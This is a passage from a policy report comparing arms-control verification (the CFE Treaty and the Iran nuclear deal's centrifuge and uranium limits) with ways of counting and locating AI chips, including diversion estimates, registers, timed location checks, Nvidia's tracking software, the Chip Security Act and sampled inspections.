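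NATO members bargained over how to divide the inspections they would carry out. The United States was allotted 45 of the 251 planned for the first phase, about 18%, although it had to accept only 8% of the inspections that NATO countries received. Some smaller allies gave up their turns in return for places on American teams. The inspecting country paid for travel to the host's border.

The eastern states had no comparable arrangement. Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, counts 2,351 inspections by November 1995 and finds that the eastern states had received more than twice as many as they made. Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova had made none. All parties had formally equal rights to inspect, but these were of little use to governments that could not afford inspections. NATO partly made up for this by inviting eastern inspectors onto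 its teams and giving eastern governments access to its database.

### The weapons destroyed

By mid-November 1995 the parties had removed 47,424 weapons, 95% of the number required, including 18,295 tanks. Inspectors recorded the serial numbers of weapons due to be destroyed, then returned to check them against the remains. Germany, which had taken over East Germany's arsenal, spent more than 100 million marks on its reductions. Belarus stopped destroying weapons in February 1995, saying it would rather sell its surplus tanks than pay to destroy them, and resumed that October after Germany promised help.

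The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* gives a later total of more than 52,000 items by 2008, while Zellner and Dunay's *When the Past Meets the Future* gives 58,000 for a much earlier date. The higher figure may include weapons destroyed outside the treaty area. Either way, CFE led to far more destruction than the naval treaties had, though Wallner objects that some countries met their limits by exporting weapons to other regions.

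### New countries and changing alliances

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and the Soviet Union broke up that December, before the treaty had taken effect. In May 1992 eight of the successor states met in Tashkent and divided the Soviet share among themselves. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did not take part. The rules for dividing a group's limit still worked after the group had dissolved, because the new states could split an existing number without reopening talks with NATO.

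The regional limits worked less well when circumstances changed. The negotiators had drawn the flanks with an attack on Norway or Turkey in mind, but Russia now faced fighting in the Caucasus. It could keep only 580 armoured combat vehicles in active units on its flanks, and by November 1995, with a war under way in Chechnya, it was in breach. In May 1996 the parties applied the old limits to a smaller area and set higher ones for Russia's original flank territory. From 1999 Russia could have 3,700 armoured combat vehicles there, including those in storage, up from 1,380. Its overall limit did not change, but the other governments had in effect raised the regional ceiling to about what Russia already had.

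When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, they still belonged to the eastern group under the treaty. NATO members' national limits then added up to 22,664 tanks, more than the 20,000 meant for one alliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Endgame*. NATO members actually held 16,540 tanks.

In November 1999 the parties signed an adapted treaty that dropped the groups. Each country would have a national ceiling on its own forces and a territorial ceiling on all ground weapons within its borders, whoever owned them. Most countries set the two equal, so a government that wanted to host foreign tanks would have to keep fewer of its own. A limit on chips could use either kind of ceiling. An American company's servers in Abu Dhabi would count towards the American total under a national ceiling and the Emirati total under a territorial one.

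### Suspension and withdrawal

The adapted treaty needed ratification by all 30 parties and never came into force. NATO countries refused to ratify until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised in a separate political document. Russia objected that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had meanwhile joined NATO with no limits on their forces, because the original treaty had no way to admit these countries.

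In December 2007 Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which had a clause for withdrawal but none for suspension. It stopped sending data and accepting inspectors. Both sides were well below their overall limits. That January, Russia had declared 23,266 weapons against a limit of 28,216, and the 22 NATO members in the treaty held 61,281 against a limit of 101,697. The two sides disagreed about where Russian troops were stationed, which countries the limits covered, and whether NATO members should ratify the treaty's 1999 revision.

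NATO members kept sending data to Russia for almost four years. In November 2011 the United States stopped and closed its bases to Russian inspectors, but said it would stay within the numerical limits and continue to apply the treaty with the other parties.

Russia announced its withdrawal from the CFE Treaty in May 2023, more than a year after it invaded Ukraine, and left on 7 November. The NATO members in the treaty said the same day that they would suspend it, and the United States did so a month later. Suspension allowed them to move more forces to Romania and Bulgaria, and meant that Ukraine's supporters no longer had to share data with governments close to Moscow. Simonet (2025), in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, asks whether the treaty could still inspire a ceasefire in Ukraine.

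## Limits on Iran's uranium enrichment

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its capacity to enrich uranium under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The deal capped machines that could make either fuel for power stations or material for a bomb, whereas the naval, nuclear and European treaties had capped finished weapons. AI chips also have both harmless and dangerous uses, and they vary greatly in speed, as Iran's machines did.

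### Centrifuges and separative work

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and a weapon normally needs about 90%. Iran raises the share with gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 moves outwards, leaving richer gas near the middle. Each centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect 160 or more in a cascade, where each stage passes richer gas to the next.

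The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much separation a machine performs. The formula is

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, T and F are the kilograms of enriched product, waste and starting material, and p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Simon Henderson give an example in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*. A large power reactor uses 25 tonnes of 3.75% fuel a year, made from 210 tonnes of natural uranium. That leaves 185 tonnes of waste containing about 0.3%, so the work comes to

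25,000 × 3.00 + 185,000 × 5.77 − 210,000 × 4.87 ≈ 120,000 SWU

Enriching enough uranium for one weapon takes only about 5,000 SWU. A plant that could fuel a single reactor could make enough for 24 weapons a year. So a limit low enough to keep Iran well away from a bomb would also keep it from fuelling its own power stations.

Most of the enrichment work comes at the start, because the early stages have to process so much uranium-238. The table applies the formula to 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90%, the amount the IAEA counts as one weapon's worth.

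| Starting material | Approximate work to reach one weapon's worth (SWU) |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,000 |
| 3.67% uranium | 1,500 |
| 20% uranium | 290 |
| 60% uranium | 60 |

### From one year to 5,060 machines

American officials wanted Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one weapon if it broke the deal, to be at least a year. The Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (2024), a guide by researchers at Harvard, put Iran's breakout time before the deal at two to three months.

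A breakout time of one year was meant to give inspectors time to notice a violation and governments time to respond. Heinonen estimated in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that the IAEA would notice an open violation within about two weeks, and that its board would need another week or two to act. If Iran hid the violation, analysing dust samples and checking the results would take at least three months.

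The negotiators could then work back from the year to a number of machines. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, performs roughly 1 SWU a year, so with natural uranium as the starting material

breakout time = 5,000 ÷ (5,060 machines × 1 SWU a year) ≈ 1 year

The limits below are from *Annex I*, the agreement's nuclear chapter, which is on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The earlier figures are for November 2013, when an interim agreement froze much of the programme.

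| Limit | November 2013 | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1s enriching uranium at Natanz, the main plant | about 9,000 | 5,060 | 10 years |
| IR-1s installed at all sites | 18,472 | 6,104 | 10 to 15 years |
| Newer IR-2m machines installed | 1,008 | None | 10 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride | 7,154 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest enrichment level | No limit | 3.67% | 15 years |
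| Enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | Permitted | None | 15 years |

A cap on centrifuges alone would not have kept Iran a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a weapon. Starting with several tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.67%, Iran would already have done more than two thirds of the work. The 300 kilograms that the deal allowed contains only about a quarter of what one weapon requires, and would shorten the time calculated above by around two months. American officials still estimated about 12 months because Iran had arranged its cascades to make reactor fuel, and the cascades would have worked less efficiently at higher enrichment levels. The deal therefore limited Iran to 30 cascades "in their current configurations".

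Critics objected that Iran could keep thousands of centrifuges in storage as spares. The political scientist Alan Kuperman called it "laughable" to assume that a government racing for a bomb would leave them there. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* accepts that Iran would use them, but argues that installing, balancing and spinning thousands of machines takes considerable time. This argument is convincing for the first few months of a breakout but weaker for the rest of the year.

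The negotiators also had to decide when enriched uranium stopped counting toward the 300-kilogram limit. Finished fuel for Russian-supplied reactors was exempt. Fuel made in Iran would be exempt only if a technical group agreed that nobody could readily turn it back into gas. A similar test could apply to chips that an owner claims to have disabled.

### Machines of different speed

For its first ten years, the deal allowed only one type of centrifuge, the IR-1, to enrich uranium for use, so it needed no exchange rate between types. But the IR-1's output was uncertain. Heinonen and Henderson report that Washington assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year and Tehran 0.66. In 2014 the head of Iran's atomic agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that the machines yielded a little under 2 in practice. He was probably measuring the mass of the gas rather than the uranium in it, which gives a figure about 1.5 times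 as large. A chip's speed is similarly ambiguous when quoted without its number format.

The table shows how long 5,060 machines would take to perform 5,000 SWU at each rate. The figures for newer machines come from the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges*, which estimates their output in full cascades.

| Machine | SWU a year each | Months for one weapon's worth | Machines equal to 5,060 IR-1s at 1 SWU |
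|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1, Iran's figure | 0.66 | 18 | 7,670 |
| IR-1, US assumption | 0.9 to 1.0 | 12 to 13 | 5,060 to 5,620 |
| IR-1, from Salehi's remark | 1.3 | 9 | 3,890 |
| IR-4 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 1,530 |
| IR-2m | 3.67 | 3.2 | 1,380 |

Replacing every IR-1 with an IR-2m would cut a year to about three months without changing the number of machines.

Heinonen and Henderson wanted the deal to cap Iran's installed capacity at 5,000 SWU a year as well as the number of machines. The final text partly did this. It required Iran and the IAEA to agree on a procedure for measuring the performance of the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4, and the Belfer Center explains that a significant improvement in the IR-1 would have counted as exceeding the cap. Iran could not have got round the limit through better engineering, provided that inspectors could measure the improvement.

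### The schedule for newer machines

Negotiators could not take away Iran's knowledge of how to build better centrifuges, so they limited how quickly it could test and produce them. The deal took effect on 16 January 2016, and its time limits ran from that date.

| Period | What Iran could do |
|---|---|
| Years 1 to 8½ | Test small numbers of newer machines with uranium, including up to 10 IR-4s in a cascade |
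| From year 8½ | Test up to 30 IR-6s and 30 IR-8s together |
| Years 9 and 10 | Make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, without rotors |
| After year 10 | Make complete IR-6s and IR-8s at the same rate |
| Years 11 to 15 | Replace IR-1s according to a confidential plan |

For the first ten years, Iran had to remix the enriched and depleted uranium from its IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuge tests so that no enriched uranium accumulated. Its scientists could design new centrifuges on a computer, but needed approval from a commission of the deal's participants before building a prototype. In years 9 and 10, Iran could make IR-6s and IR-8s without rotors, the tubes that spin inside a centrifuge. These couldn't enrich uranium, but Iran would have had 400 nearly complete machines of each type by the start of year 11.

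The limit of 200 IR-8s a year applied to the rate of manufacture, and would have allowed about 1,000 by the end of year 13. If each could perform 24 SWU a year, as Iran claimed, 1,000 of them would have had nearly five times the capacity of the 5,060 IR-1s.

Some of the Belfer Center's contributors expected breakout time to return to two or three months by year 15, while others thought it could fall to a few weeks. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculates that a four-week breakout time with only 300 kilograms in stock would take 13 times the original capacity, or about 65,000 IR-1s. This supports keeping the stockpile cap longer than the cap on centrifuges, as the deal did. The deal's timetable only delayed a capability, as does the one-generation lag in the American schedule for validated firms.

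### Inspecting the whole chain

Inspectors could not find a secret plant by counting centrifuges in known halls, so the deal let them track both uranium and centrifuges from an early stage of production.

| Stage | What inspectors could do | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore concentrate | Verify how much Iran produced or imported and follow it to the conversion plant | 25 years |
| Rotor tubes and bellows (flexible joints between tubes) | Number and count every one, and monitor the equipment that made them | 20 years |
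| Stored centrifuges | Monitor them continuously and confirm that a machine had failed before Iran replaced it | 15 years |
| Enrichment halls at Natanz | Visit daily, measure enrichment levels continuously and use electronic seals | 15 years |

To build a bomb in secret, Iran would have needed a hidden plant and hidden sources of both uranium and centrifuges. Monitoring centrifuge manufacture is especially useful when one cascade can fit in a small building, because inspectors can look for missing parts without knowing where the building is. The equivalent for AI chips would be a count that begins at the factory.

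For places Iran had not declared, the IAEA could ask for an explanation and then request access. After the request for access, Iran had 14 days to reach an arrangement with the agency, the commission had another seven to decide what to do, and Iran had three more to comply. Five of the commission's eight members could decide, so the four Western governments and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China together. But the 24 days began only when the agency requested access, and the explanation stage before that had no deadline.

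The delay mattered less for uranium than for other work. In 2003, Iran had more than six months to clean a centrifuge workshop called Kalaye Electric, but inspectors still found enriched uranium particles there. In 2004, Iran bulldozed a suspected research site at Lavisan-Shian and planted a garden before letting inspectors in, and they found no trace of nuclear activity. Inspectors also relied on foreign spies to learn where to look. Western intelligence agencies had discovered Natanz and Fordow before Iran installed centrifuges there.

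### The deal in force and its collapse

By January 2016 the IAEA had certified that Iran had eliminated 98% of its enriched uranium, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and stopped enriching at Fordow, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In its quarterly reports, the agency then found Iran within its enrichment limits until mid-2019. Iran twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, which is used in certain reactors, and corrected this by exporting some.

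The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had found no breach of the uranium limits. Iran had accepted the limits in return for sanctions relief, and a year later it began to abandon them. It passed the 300-kilogram limit in July 2019, dropped the cap on centrifuges in January 2020 and began enriching to 60% in April 2021. It also installed thousands of newer models.

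By 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The old limit was 300 kilograms of gas, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, so the stock was nearly 49 times the limit. It included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimates that Iran's centrifuges could have produced enough weapon-grade uranium for five weapons in about a week. Turning that uranium into usable weapons would have taken longer.

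The deal had a procedure for restoring UN sanctions that no country could veto. After a complaint, the old sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could block that vote. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and the earlier resolutions applied again from 28 September, according to a resolution quoted in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The earlier resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, so the legal limit is now zero machines. Iran, Russia and China reject the sanctions' return as invalid.

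### The gap in the records

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's additional monitoring. It let some IAEA cameras keep running but withheld the recordings, and had the cameras removed in June 2022. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment halls. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that just before the strikes of June 2025 the agency confirmed that all of Iran's enrichment remained under its supervision. But inspectors had lost access to the workshops that made, assembled and tested centrifuges.

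The IAEA calls an unbroken record of this kind "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors can count 10,000 centrifuges in a hall, but without production records they cannot tell whether Iran made 10,000 or 10,200. Reopening the workshops to inspectors would show them only what Iran made from then on.

The possible error matters because Iran's 60% uranium needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. A cascade of 170 IR-2m centrifuges performs about 620 SWU a year, so it could enrich enough of that uranium for one weapon in roughly five weeks, not counting setup time. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an Institute for Science and International Security estimate that Iran had nearly 22,000 centrifuges at its main sites before the 2025 strikes. A hidden cascade of 170 would be less than 1% of that total.

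### After the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The Institute for Science and International Security judged that the strikes had disabled nearly all the centrifuges in the known plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law.

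In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran formally ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stockpile and centrifuges. Iranian officials say the country no longer enriches uranium, but its stock of uranium enriched to 60% probably survived the strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

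The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. By June the IAEA could not say how large Iran's uranium stockpile was, where it was, or how many centrifuges Iran had. Early in the year, satellite images had shown regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but the agency could not check what the vehicles carried.

Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, the day of the first strikes. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA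 to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

Iran says it will resume inspections when conditions permit, but that talks cannot proceed while President Trump threatens further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and wants assurances that what inspectors learn will stay confidential. Governments that open their data centres to foreign inspectors could also worry that attackers will use their declarations to choose targets. Inspectors have not been inside any of Iran's bombed nuclear sites since June 2025, and since the attacks of February 2026 they have visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. Under the IAEA's guidelines, they should have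 been checking Iran's uranium enriched to 60% every month.

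## Checking chips after delivery

American officials count AI chips mainly when companies sell them. That may be enough for a limit on deliveries, but a limit on what a country has installed depends on where the chips are years later, and officials have few ways to find out.

### What officials know now

BIS learns from licence applications who wants chips and how many. Licence conditions can require more information, such as the lists of remote users that exporters of H200s to China must supply. But many of the largest buyers no longer need licences. BIS still collects reports of sales to American firms in Malaysia and Singapore, but not of sales to the exempt firms in the UAE.

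BIS can also send officials to look at the chips, but it has fallen behind on such visits before. By 2002, about 700 of the visits that Congress had ordered for exported computers were still outstanding. Nvidia also checks customers' sites, and on 30 November 2026 it promised to continue.

The best-known discrepancy came from comparing import records with one of Nvidia's own counts. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US officials suspect of selling Chinese companies access to restricted chips, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 missing chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, more than twice what the Diffusion Rule allocated to a whole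 country. Nobody has proved where they went, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none reached China.

### Estimates of diverted chips

Epoch AI combined two calculations to estimate that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

One way to estimate how many chips are diverted starts with chips leaving legitimate trade. Epoch listed the cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. Its central assumption is that a quarter of diversion is detected, a rate influenced by estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. The result depends heavily on this guess.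 If 200,000 H100-equivalents of the known cases were genuine, a detection rate of 80% would imply 250,000 in total, and a rate of 10% would imply 2 million.

It also depends on two cases, those of Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, which account for about nine tenths of the 282,000. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China.

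The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the quantity each one handles. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and also allowed for chips that buyers brought in without a middleman. This gives a central estimate of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the list of cases.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
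|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch converted an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist to get the CNAS figure. Aqib Zakaria made the estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The three estimates overlap, but they are not independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch borrowed the CNAS method for counting sellers.

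Diversion makes chip counts too low for the country where the chips end up and too high for the countries they passed through, where sales records still include them. On Epoch's central estimate, a count of China's legal imports and domestic production would have missed about a third of its compute.

### Registers of serial numbers

A register would track each chip by its serial number. The factory would enter the chip, each owner would record its transfer to the next, and the data centre would report when it installed the chip and when it scrapped it. The United States and Russia tracked missiles in a similar way under New START.

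*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking international AI agreements, seven of which include a register of chip locations. Chips suit such a register because few companies make them. TSMC dominates the step that packages processors with their memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Inspectors at a small number of plants could therefore record nearly every new chip. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain true in the coming years, because a secret factory for such chips would be too large and complicated to build.

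A register records where a chip should be. Even if all of Megaspeed's purchases had been registered, officials would have spotted the gap only if Megaspeed had reported each installation honestly and someone had compared those reports with its imports.

The chips already in use are harder to register. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but has located only 15% of them in specific buildings. It attributes 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Nvidia's sales records would help to find the first buyer of an old chip, but not anyone who bought it second-hand. A register would also need China's cooperation to include Huawei's chips.

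The technology for a register exists, but there is no legal duty to report. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that Congress should make the record compulsory, partly because a later treaty could rely on it.

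### Timing a chip's replies

A register would be more useful if officials could check from a distance that a chip is where its owner says. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged in 2024 that the most promising way was to time the chip's replies. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip returns it with a digital signature that identifies that particular chip, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light,

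distance to the chip ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to a chip and gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because the signal can't travel faster than light. That rules out Hainan, China's southernmost province, which is about 1,900 kilometres away. Signals in fibre-optic cables travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the straightest route, so a chip usually looks farther away than it is. Using several servers in different directions can narrow the area. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 servers would give good accuracy worldwide.

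Estimates of how accurately a chip can be located vary. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank that supports the bill, gives a median error of about 60 miles (97 kilometres), close enough to identify the country almost every time. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure of 20 miles at best from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Either would normally be enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia and not in Shanghai, but enforcing a national ceiling sometimes requires more accuracy. Only a narrow strait separates Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, so an error of 20 miles could put a chip in the wrong country's total.

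The timing test can't show who is using the chip, so it does not help with remote access. It also doesn't work on a chip that is switched off or disconnected. Officials would have to decide how long a chip may go without responding before they treat it as missing, and a short limit would produce many false alarms from machines under repair.

Sources disagree about how soon the method could be in use. James Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia would only need to update the chips' built-in software, which he did not think would be much work. Grunewald told Transformer (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*) that modern AI chips can already prove their identity cryptographically. Engineers have demonstrated the technique with H100s. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About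 AI Development* (2024), because each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else. They expect the method to require new chips with better protection against tampering, or a second processor with such protection beside each existing chip.

These judgements differ mainly because the writers assume different opponents. Petrie and Grunewald discuss export controls, where the opponent is a smuggler who wants to resell thousands of chips cheaply. Scher and Thiergart assume a government willing to spend heavily on breaking an agreement. The timing test looks good enough to use against smugglers now, but would need years of work to be good enough against such a government.

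### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. An operator installs a small program on its servers, which reports on the chips to a service run by Nvidia and uses the chips' digital signatures to confirm that they are genuine. Nvidia estimates location from the servers' data and the speed of their replies, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia designed the software to observe chips, with no means of disabling them, according to TechSpot.

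On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" based outside the United States, companies whose business is renting out AI chips, to use the software. Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips, which is well under 1% of the 20.2 million that Epoch counts. It did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused. Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia supports the signed identity reports only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. If so, the H100s and H200s that make up much of the existing stock would lack the strongest part of the check, even though engineers have shown that an H100 can sign such reports.

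The requirement also leaves out American companies. American-run data centres in Qatar are due to get 200,000 of the 300,000 chips in the country's quota, so the software might be compulsory for only a third of those chips.

An honest operator can use Fleet Intelligence to show auditors that its chips are in place, but the software does not reveal chips that don't have it installed. To find those, BIS would have to compare each operator's list with Nvidia's sales records. Nvidia has promised to support BIS audits but has not promised to send the agency its data routinely. International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said it would gladly adopt the software if this helped its customers get approval, though it worried that the new rules would slow sales to buyers who had already passed screening (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).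 If BIS approved monitored sites faster, operators would have a reason to install the software voluntarily.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But within three weeks the company announced its own location requirement, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

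The bill is close to becoming law. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed it and other chip measures on 3 December 2026 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his was the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. At a hearing the same day Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia's board had reinstated as chief executive in November, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. As of 4 December leaders had not released the final text, and Congress had not voted on it.

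Under the committee's version from March, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The department could meet this requirement with any one of several kinds, including location checks based on timed replies and periodic audits at the buyer's site. The deadlines are longer than in the original bill.

| Step | Deadline in May 2025 | Deadline in March 2026 |
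|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year |
| Require reports of tampering and failed checks | 180 days | 1 year |
| Finish studying stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |

After the study, the department would have up to two more years to require the stronger mechanisms, and could decide not to. If the president signs the defence bill in December 2026, the basic checks might not start until December 2027, and any stronger ones might not start until the end of 2030. The department may move faster, and Rehman urges it to.

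Rehman also objects to the word "periodic". An owner who can predict an audit has time to prepare for it, which is why New START inspectors gave little more than a day's notice. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations, since "periodic" doesn't rule out visits at random times.

The bill has a more basic limitation for a national ceiling, because its purpose is to show whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern" such as China. A chip that moved from Malaysia to Thailand would pass that test but would change both countries' totals. The department would need the optional record of locations to count chips by country.

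### Visits and samples

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections need no new technology and could start immediately. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to confirm that none leave between visits. They don't need to see every chip. If a share s of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check n of them chosen at random, then

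chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If a country declares 50,000 chips but 500 of them (1%) are missing, checking 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

| Share missing | Chips missing out of 50,000 | Chance of finding a gap with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
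|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | almost 100% | about 60 |
| 1% | 500 | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 26% | about 2,900 |

The number of chips inspectors need to check hardly depends on the size of the declared stock. Checking 300 chips out of 5 million would still give a 95% chance of finding a 1% gap, so inspecting a large country need not take many more checks than inspecting a small one, though it may take more travel.

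The calculation assumes that inspectors choose each chip separately. It would be easier to open whole servers, which usually hold eight H100s each, but chips are likely to go missing a whole server at a time. If 1% of the servers were gone, checking 38 servers (304 chips) would reveal it only about 32% of the time. Inspectors would have to look for about 300 servers to have a 95% chance of finding one missing.

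Inspectors would also find some chips missing for innocent reasons. If 1% of chips were typically away for repair, about three in a sample of 300 would be missing. The owner would therefore have to report repairs before the visit, as the United States and Russia reported missiles that left their bases. Inspectors could confirm that a chip is the one on the list by checking its signed identity instead of its label.

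Even a perfect result would not rule out undeclared sites. If a country declared 50,000 chips and had another 50,000 in a building it never mentioned, all 300 checks would succeed.

CSET compared the costs of visits and timed replies and found timed replies the better value. It recommends using them for most checks, supported by a few visits. Timed replies can cover every connected chip every day, while visits can show whether the replies are genuine. This combination suits a supplier such as the United States, which can make location software a condition of sale. Rival governments would probably start with visits, because neither would readily trust the other's software.

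### Power use and satellite images

To find undeclared sites, governments would have to look for the buildings. AI data centres use a lot of electricity and need large cooling systems, which satellites can photograph without anyone's permission. These signs are weaker at smaller sites. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres of at least this power worldwide |
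|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units, on a site that fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better.

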